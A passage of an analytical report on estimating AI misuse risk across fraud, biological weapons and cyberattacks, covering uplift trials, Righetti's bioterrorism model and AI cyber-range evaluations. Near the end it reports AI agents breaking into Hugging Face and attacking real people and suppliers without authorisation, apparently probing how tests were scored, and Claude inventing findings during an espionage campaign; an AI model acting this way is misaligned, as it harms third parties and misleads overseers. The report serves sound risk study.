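A calculation with invented inputs illustrates how far the fraud record should change someone's view of another crime. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds on the claim that the later steps of a crime, rather than access to AI's capabilities, limit what offenders achieve. She judges the fraud evidence to be three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds for fraud become three to one, so her belief in the claim rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

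For another crime, she has to allow for the possibility that evidence from fraud is irrelevant. Suppose she sees a 30 per cent chance that the other crime shares fraud's structure. If it does, her belief should be 75 per cent there too, and if it doesn't, her belief should stay at 50 per cent:

$$0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.575$$

The evidence that raised her belief about fraud by 25 points raises her belief about the other crime by only 7.5 points. The next table shows how her belief about the other crime changes with her two judgements.

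| Belief about fraud | 30% chance of shared structure | 60% chance of shared structure |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57.5% | 65% |
| 90% | 62% | 74% |
| 100% | 65% | 80% |

Even if she became certain about fraud, her belief about the other crime would rise only to 65 per cent. It would rise just as much if she stayed 75 per cent confident about fraud but learned that the chance of a shared structure is 60 per cent instead of 30. Once she has a reasonable picture of fraud, she may therefore learn more about the other crime by comparing the two than by studying fraud further.

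The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that if the crimes differ, the difference favours neither answer. A crime with no money to collect has one fewer later step that could limit offenders, so she might fall back to 40 per cent instead of 50. The result would then be 50.5 per cent, so the fraud evidence would barely change her estimate. The factor of three may also be too high, because the most likely limit in the scam compounds is labour, which AI can partly replace.

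### Average harm and extreme harm

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites researchers who define "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Suppose that AI adds 100,000 frauds a year that cost $10,000 each, and also creates a 1 per cent chance each year of a single attack that costs $100 billion. Both add $1 billion a year on average. (These numbers are invented too.)

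The frauds would add $1 billion to recorded losses every year, about 5 per cent of the total reported to the FBI in 2025. The attack would most likely add nothing over ten years, since the chance of a decade without one is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 per cent. After such a decade, an analyst could correctly report that AI misuse had added only 5 per cent to losses, but her figure would leave out half of the expected harm.

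Ten years without a mass-casualty attack would teach a forecaster little about how likely one is. If she initially thought a 1 per cent yearly chance and no chance at all were equally likely, those ten years would lower her belief in the 1 per cent chance only from 50 to 47.5 per cent. Fraud also gives defenders time to react, because banks can refund some victims and use their cases to protect others. The losses from an attack that kills a million people can't be reversed, and any lessons would come too late for its victims.

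The 1 per cent was invented, so none of this shows that the attack deserves as much attention as the fraud. If the chance were 0.01 per cent, the average harm would fall to $10 million a year. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "tempting" to estimate probabilities for uncertain outcomes and then compare costs and benefits. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true size is zero and more research could settle the question. They use the term for AI systems that act against their users' intentions, but we can have the same doubt about a misuse that has never occurred.

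Amodei argues that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk when he adds up the chances across millions of people and several years. If AI made two million people capable of an attack, and each had a one in ten million chance of carrying one out in a given year, the chance of at least one attack in five years would be 63 per cent. If each person's chance were one in a billion, it would be 1 per cent.

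Amodei says the best objection to his view is that bad actors may not use models that could help them. Many may lack the patience for months of work or not want a weapon that could infect them. The fraud record can't show whether this objection is right, because people who use chatbots to steal are after money, which doesn't motivate most mass killers.

### Judging a misuse that nobody has observed

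Goldstein and Sastry developed their framework to assess how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. In a summary published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they leave severity to other research. They divide the assessment into three stages: *plausibility*, *performance* and *observed use*.

At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether the system can do the harmful task at all, usually by red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users. A near miss can make a misuse plausible, because users may later improve the system with better instructions, tools or further training. A failed test is harder to interpret, since a different prompt might have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

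Performance covers how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task compared with the tools an offender already has. The phishing trials and the ratings by Mai and colleagues belong to this stage. Observed use covers what people do with the system. Investigators look at exactly what it is used for, by what type of actor and how often, because one person who asks about a chemical weapon once is less worrying than dozens of groups that keep asking.

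When nobody has observed a misuse, researchers can still study its plausibility and how well AI systems perform it, and the results can raise or lower the estimated risk. If a system can't do a task even after researchers have trained it for that task, or does it no better than a search engine, offenders have little reason to use it. But good performance in a test doesn't show that anyone wants to use the system that way.

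A lack of observed cases is stronger evidence that a misuse isn't happening when investigators would be likely to notice it. Suppose an analyst thinks a misuse is as likely to be happening as not. If investigators would notice it 90 per cent of the time, the lack of observed cases should lower her estimate to 9 per cent. If they would notice it 10 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall only to 47 per cent. A successful attack that killed thousands would be very hard to miss, so the lack of observed cases is good evidence that none has happened, but much weaker evidence that nobody is preparing one.

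Investigators can also look for the wrong misuse. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publicly available encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. Similarly, terrorists might use a language model to plan the timing and place of an attack rather than to design a chemical, and an analyst who searched only for questions about chemistry would miss this.

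Even an accurate observation can become outdated, a difficulty that Goldstein and Sastry call projection. In February 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* described attackers' rate of AI adoption as low. Eleven months later, forum members were using Claude on a large scale, although mostly for ordinary programming. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts to forecast what later systems will be able to do, but the record of such forecasts is mixed. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts were right.

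The framework covers only misuses that someone has thought to investigate, and mainly those in which people use a system as a tool rather than those in which it acts on its own. Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to rely on any one stage. People rely on a single stage when they dismiss a risk only because forums show little discussion of it (observed use), or cite only an alarming laboratory result (plausibility or performance).

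### Quiet forums and rising losses

Sceptics have a good argument from the crime forums, where beginners had a strong financial reason to make chatbots work but gained little from them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that biological weapons have been used extremely rarely, though it adds that this is no reason to be complacent. It also says that hype rarely helps to manage the risk.

Quiet forums don't prove that other kinds of misuse are unlikely. The beginners on those forums had ready-made scripts and still had to turn their crimes into money, whereas an attacker who wants to destroy something may have no such scripts and doesn't need to make money. A sceptic would have a better argument by naming the step that stops offenders in the other crime and showing that current AI systems don't help with it.

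There is also evidence for treating fraud as a warning about other misuse. Criminals adopt general AI products quickly and find ways round safeguards, and AI companies may see only part of an operation. All of this could help someone with worse intentions. An opinion article in TIME argues that a person exploring AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that safety systems built only to detect the worst cases would miss the signs.

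However, TIME's argument concerns people who already want to kill, which is not what motivates romance scammers. Fraud losses can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Even a rise that AI did cause may come from faster translation, which does little to help someone without a laboratory build a biological weapon. Rising fraud would be a more relevant warning if the tricks that defeat safeguards against scams also worked on requests about weapons. Developers can test whether they do without waiting for an attack.

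## Applying the lessons to biological misuse

Biology researchers have run a kind of experiment that the fraud literature lacks, a randomised comparison of novices doing a long practical job with and without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

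Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). On this measure AI did not detectably help novices, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference.

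Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

People with AI did make more partial progress. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The trial ended too soon to show whether people who got further in eight weeks would finish in sixteen or stop at a later obstacle that AI does nothing to remove.

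The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that depended on exact genetic sequences. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Beginners on the crime forums had a similar difficulty because they could not tell which part of a chatbot's program was wrong.

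### Why written tests show larger effects

Anthropic reported a much larger effect for Claude Opus 4. In its trial, novices with the model did 2.53 times as well on a planning task as people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, some with AI and some without, and reported that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate.

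That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. The share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result for those questions depends on a few people.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI against without |
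|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% finished; about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems at a computer | About 17% against 5% correct |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Novices | Planning | 2.53 times the result without AI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with PhD-level training | Planning | Score of 0.64 against 0.37 |

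As in the fraud experiments, the results depend on what AI is compared with, which outcome is measured and who is being helped. The studies made much the same comparison, with control groups that had the internet without AI, but they measured very different outcomes. A written plan can score higher and still fail in practice. Anthropic found that even the best plans in its latest trial would not have been fully workable. In the laboratory, a novice also has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

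How much help can multiply the success rate also depends on how many people succeed without it. When only 5 per cent do, help could raise the rate by a factor of up to 20. In the laboratory trial, 55 per cent grew cells successfully without AI, so even perfect help could have raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8. With AI, 69 per cent succeeded, which is 1.25 times the rate without it.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's figure of 2.53 lies just inside the range that the laboratory trial did not rule out. Together, the trials support a large effect of mid-2025 models on written biology tasks and a small or uncertain effect on novices' practical work. The newer evidence comes from written tasks, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

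The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025, measures something between book knowledge and laboratory skill. Each question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks which of several explanations are correct. An answer scores only if it identifies every correct explanation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in January 2026 that specialists scored 22 per cent, teams of experts about 40 per cent and the best AI about 45 per cent.

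These scores are good evidence that models know things virologists thought people could learn only through practice. But the test compares AI alone with experts alone, so it doesn't measure uplift, the benefit a person gets from using AI. It also supplies a clear description of the problem, which a novice may be unable to write. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting the most from the models even on written questions.

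### Skill, materials and motive

The case against alarm is that information was never the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and found no statistically significant uplift in those comparing AI with the internet. The two with published sample sizes had 45 and 100 participants. Another study had alarmed people by showing that students could gather dangerous information from chatbots, but it had no comparison group using the internet alone. The phishing trial on older people had the same flaw, since it included no human-written emails for comparison.

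Peppin and colleagues add that an attacker also needs specialist training, equipment and materials, and that when they wrote, no study had linked better information to success at these later steps. The laboratory trial has since tested part of that link, and its main result supports their argument. Their conclusion about written information now looks weaker, because the trials with 2025 and 2026 models do find uplift in that area.

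Motive may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They said biological weapons are rare partly because they are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. Attackers can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and protecting their own side would give them away. For almost any purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not make biological weapons relatively more attractive.

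The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports both explanations. It spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times to make biological ones, and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Money didn't remove the technical obstacles, but the group wanted mass casualties badly enough to keep trying. A single case can't show how common such failures or such groups are.

Experts disagree widely about how many people could get past these barriers today. When Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes, one estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory step is and whether others in a shared laboratory would notice someone doing such work over a long period.

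The signs that reveal a bottleneck in fraud, such as the price of laundering, can't settle such disputes, because almost nobody attempts this crime.

The capacity model doesn't fit well either, because it describes a gang with a steady flow of frauds. A lone attacker makes one attempt, which has to succeed at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three independent steps and he has a 10 per cent chance at each. His overall chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If AI raises his chance at one step to 50 per cent, his overall chance rises to 5 in 1,000, although the other two steps are as hard as before. Partial help can therefore matter more in biology than in a fraud limited by mule accounts, although the overall chance may still be tiny.

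The main reply to the sceptics is that AI is weakening the skill barrier as well as the information barrier. Moulange thinks the Virology Capabilities Test refutes the argument that hands-on knowledge will always protect us, though he accepts that it can't test physical skills such as pipetting. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because it takes years of experience to connect and recall so many scattered facts. If he is right, a model could supply much of what looks like skill, though the laboratory trial suggests that models had not yet done so for beginners.

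### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, turns these arguments into numbers. He works at GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, and is also a senior author of the laboratory trial. His model covers individuals or groups of up to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, who cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six factors:

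$$\text{Expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

*A* is the number of people who could afford the equipment, and *L* is the share of them who could do the laboratory work. *O* is the share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles outside a well-run laboratory, including the police. *R* is the share of that group who would try in a given year, *E* is the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does. (*A* and *L* have different meanings in the four-factor model.) Multiplying the first four factors gives the number of attempts a year.

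Righetti then imagines a future AI system that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning, with no safeguards. The arrows in the table show what changes in this scenario. The last two rows are simple products of the rows above.

| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could afford it (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
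| Could do the laboratory work (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome other obstacles (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Expected attempts per 100 years | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

(His summary labels the *O* row as the share whom someone would catch or stop, but the model uses it as the share who succeed. One version of the summary also gives 33 per cent instead of 26.)

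He puts *E* at 20 per cent and *D* at 2.5 million deaths. In his published results, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Multiplying the central values doesn't reproduce these results exactly. It gives 124,000 and 1.1 million capable people, a yearly chance of 0.16 and 1.1 per cent, and about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths. The figures differ because Righetti runs a simulation, which draws each factor from a range many times and reports the median, or middle, result. His ranges are lopsided, with a few very high values that pull the average above the median, and several of his central inputs seem to be averages. For example, his range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. If the range is log-normal, a common lopsided shape, its median is 1 million and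 its average about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million he uses.

This matters for policy because expected harm is an average. The 90 per cent range for yearly deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000. For a log-normal range that wide, the average is about four times the median, so the estimate of 14,000 may understate the average number of deaths the model implies. But that average depends almost entirely on guesses about the worst cases.

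### How much rests on the share who would try

Attempts are so rare that Righetti has to infer *R* from other evidence, which yields estimates that vary widely. Past plots involving biological agents suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees. The rate at which Americans have tried to assassinate presidents suggests about 0.1 per million. An estimate based on the number of people with relevant extreme beliefs goes as low as 0.00002. Some of the forecasters he surveyed gave 100, though he suspects they misread the question.

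If *R* were ten times higher in every group, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 1.6 per cent without the AI system and 11 per cent with it. If *R* were ten times lower, the figures would be 0.016 and 0.11 per cent. The AI system raises the risk about sevenfold in each case. The estimate of relative risk is therefore more reliable than the estimate of absolute risk, but a government choosing between AI safeguards and hospital beds needs the absolute one.

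Even the sevenfold rise depends partly on a guess about intent. Righetti assumes that twice as many people without PhDs would try if they knew AI made success more likely. If *R* stayed the same in every group, the yearly chance in the AI scenario would be 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. Nearly half of the added risk therefore comes from the assumed increase in people who want to try, which no trial of AI skill can measure.

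Six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with strong records read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, then gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, close to his figures. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been. Some of the reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

The scenario is also still hypothetical. Righetti defines the laboratory part of it by a trial in which AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete comparable work within three months. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI than without it, with a rough interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of Righetti's threshold, although the trial was shorter and used different tasks.

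The trial raises a different question about his starting point, the assumption that 1 per cent of science graduates could do the laboratory work. Without AI, 6.6 per cent of novices in the trial completed the core tasks. The two figures may be compatible, because his figure includes people who would soon give up and the trial gave its participants a laboratory. But if the work is easier than he thinks, the risk without AI is higher and the uplift from AI may be smaller.

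### Comparison cases from other fields

With so little direct evidence, Righetti uses data from other fields. To judge whether a trained person could complete a long laboratory procedure, he looks at surgeons, who make a mistake in about 3 per cent of operations. At that error rate, a person has a 65 per cent chance of completing fourteen steps without a mistake. For practical obstacles, he looks at 23 elaborate robberies, of which five failed, and 32 plots against US presidents, of which two injured the target. He checks his estimates of how long would-be attackers keep trying against how long people stick with diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

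He reasonably treats most of these as upper or lower limits or as rough checks, but the choice of comparison can determine the estimate. The surgical error rate alone suggests that 65 per cent of skilled people would succeed, while his five comparisons of this kind together gave about 13 per cent, and he settled on 20 per cent. Surgeons also work in teams on familiar operations, and thieves whose robberies became famous are probably more skilled than most.

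Righetti's use of the assassination rate depends on two judgements. He thinks attempts to cause an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than the violent acts in his comparison. He also thinks public records miss many attempts, so he does not reduce the rate. Both judgements are plausible, but nobody has measured either, and a reader who accepted only the first would cut the forecast by a factor of ten.

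### Novices or people with some training

Most safety tests measure whether AI helps novices. Moulange argues that these are the wrong people to test, and that they are chosen partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. He told Wiblin that most studies had found that AI gave novices little meaningful help. In Anthropic's trials on biologists with PhDs, he said, Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little, Claude Opus 4 helped more, and Claude Opus 4.5 helped nearly enough to cross the company's own danger threshold.

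Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. People at the bottom fail even with help, people at the top succeed without it, and those in the middle gain most. The table uses invented values to show one such curve, assuming AI gives everyone the same small boost in effective expertise.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
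|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Some training | 38% | 62% | 24 | 1.6 |
| Expert | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

AI helps beginners most when the gain is measured as a ratio, and people with some training most when it is measured in percentage points, so two analysts could read the same curve and disagree about whom AI helps most. The total effect also depends on the size of each group. With 20 million beginners and 150,000 trained people, AI would make about 220,000 more beginners and 37,000 more trained people capable. But if trained people are ten times as likely to try, as Righetti assumes, they would add more attempts, about 1.1 every hundred years compared with 0.7 for beginners.

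His model gives a similar result for the present. Biologists with PhDs make up about a sixth of the people capable without AI but account for three-quarters of the expected attempts. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. When Google and Anthropic had experts test their models, the magazine reports, the models generally sped up skilled researchers but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor judgement.

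Evidence from the crime forums also supports Moulange, since people who could already program gained from chatbots while beginners gained almost nothing. His argument is weaker where it relies on evidence about trained biologists, because that evidence comes from written tasks, and novices' gains shrank a great deal between the computer and the laboratory. Trained people might keep more of their gains because they have the manual skill that novices lack, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that tests this. A trial of novices could also make a model seem safe when trained people could already use it to cause harm.

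### Methods, intent and delay

The methods used to study fraud carry over best to biological misuse, and correcting for unreported cases matters even more there. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that the true number of people with such intentions is more than ten a year. That gap is more than thirtyfold, several times the gap between Gallup's and the FBI's figures for the share of scams involving AI.

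Fraud is a weaker guide to intent, but it can test one assumption. Righetti assumes that when success in the laboratory becomes 11 times as likely for people with science degrees, the share who try doubles. Fraud researchers could check whether newcomers respond that strongly when a crime gets easier by counting first-time offenders before and after a useful tool appears. The forums showed few newcomers, but AI had not made hacking much easier for them, so that evidence barely tests the assumption.

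Fraud suggests that offenders adopt general AI products within months and that uses specific to a crime take longer. In biology, the work itself adds more delay. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers willing to spend one month, only about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In his survey, people who kept going for at least six months accounted for about 85 per cent of the expected laboratory successes among science graduates. An AI system that brought results within three months could therefore reach many more people than one that helped only the most patient.

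Trial results are also delayed. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, so their evidence was six months old when it appeared. In fraud, analysts can correct an outdated estimate with the next year's losses.

### One success and no learning record

In Righetti's model, the AI scenario would produce about six attempts in a hundred years, and a single one could kill millions. Six attempts are too few for defenders to learn from failed controls as banks do.

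Nobody could check the forecast in time, either. An analyst would need about 330 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured the lower yearly risk of 0.15 per cent over the higher one of 1.05 per cent by 20 to one. Counting attempts as well as epidemics would shorten this to about 60 years, if the authorities discovered every attempt and told her about it. Righetti notes that US agencies have no duty to report every plot they stop and may choose not to publicise some of them. Sharing those cases with researchers would improve estimates of intent, but most of the forecast would still depend on experiments and judgement.

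## Applying the lessons to cyber misuse

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological ones because they happen constantly, as fraud does. But unlike fraudsters, some cyberattackers want to spy or cause damage rather than make money. Cyberattackers can also now use AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little supervision. In most frauds, AI took over a few steps and people did the rest, which may be one reason its effect on total losses is so hard to find. If an agent can do every step of a cyberattack, the fraud record may be a poor guide to future cyber misuse.

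### What agents can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to take over. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

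The range was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not say how well the model would do against well-defended ones.

A model that almost never completes a long attack may need only a small improvement at each step to complete many. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step would complete the attack 3 times in 100. At 96.3 per cent it would do so 3 times in 10, and at 98.4 per cent, 6 times in 10. A later version of Mythos Preview did complete 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, although two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance.

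AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given a fixed computing budget. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

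The 4.7-month estimate is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Its weakness is that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they no longer show where it would fail.

AISI therefore built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta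 Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats to the results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection software was running, but nobody was monitoring for attacks or responding to them. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the results a lower bound, because a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them. The results show the models' capability, but AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

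In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had already named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. About three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this level out.

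Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In its tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent.

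### What attackers have done with agents

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Anthropic also reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its claims.

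Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other companies could have used to confirm it, and the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work is Anthropic's own estimate. The group also relied mostly on existing hacking tools, so AI may have added speed rather than new abilities. These doubts don't show that the campaign was invented, but they mean outsiders can't say how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have breached without Claude.

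A year later, more sources are available. ARTEX, an open-source program that its developer says he made for authorised security testing, carries out attacks largely on its own, using whichever language model the user connects to it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI warning of 13 November that criminals and states were using it widely. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and that the compromise of a backup service gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

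Governments were victims too. The European Commission shut down several applications after an attack it first detected on 22 October, and had restored most of them by 19 November. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity service found ARTEX in the attack. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada closed an export-permit system for several days, and that the British prime minister said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some welfare and pensions services offline.

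The harm in these cases is stolen data and interrupted services, neither of which is new. Hackers were stealing the records of tens of millions of people long before AI agents existed. Canada has not said who attacked it or whether they took anything. Its officials said that many of the techniques were well known and that AI let attackers find and use weaknesses faster. The FBI similarly described the threat as "familiar techniques at machine speed".

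AI labels can mislead here as they do in fraud statistics. In the same weeks, Microsoft's Outlook email service failed, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with transactions, and US airports stopped departures for more than four hours. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes an FBI official who saw no apparent connection between ARTEX and any of these. An analyst who blamed AI for every large outage that month would repeat the error of reporting total fraud as AI fraud. Analysts could also undercount AI misuse, because defenders tend to notice ARTEX's many attempts but may never learn that a more careful attacker used a model to write a program.

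### Break-ins that no attacker ordered

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to attack it. METR, a research non-profit, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in one of the institute's own cyber evaluations, in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened the agents' internet access and begun monitoring runs in real time.

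These are unauthorised actions by agents, not misuse by people, and they need different defences. Refusals help against malicious users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But refusals do nothing about an agent that starts an attack nobody requested, so developers also have to contain agents and stop them when they exceed their instructions.

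The four-factor model cannot represent such an event, because *N* counts people who attempt a crime and no person attempted one here. But the counterfactual is much simpler than in fraud. This attack would not have happened without the agents, so all of the harm is counterfactual.

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence of capability, since the agents got into a real company's systems, but it is weak evidence about criminals, who have to work with the models and safeguards available to them. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in.

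Tests give conflicting results on whether newer models are less likely to attack systems without authorisation. In a simulation OpenAI based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right because the simulations gave the models different opportunities. Neither shows how often the models would attack real systems.

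The two kinds of harm could also combine. A criminal who uses an agent to attack one company may find that it has also attacked five others, including some he would have avoided for fear of the police. Misuse forecasts based on the assumption that an agent does only what its user wants would miss these extra victims.

### Cash-out when an agent does the break-in

A thief who gets into a company's network still has to turn that access into money. If a gang can't collect and launder ransoms from all the companies it already breaks into, an AI agent that triples its break-ins adds little beyond letting it choose richer victims. To this extent, the difficulty of collecting and laundering money limits for-profit cybercrime as it does fraud.

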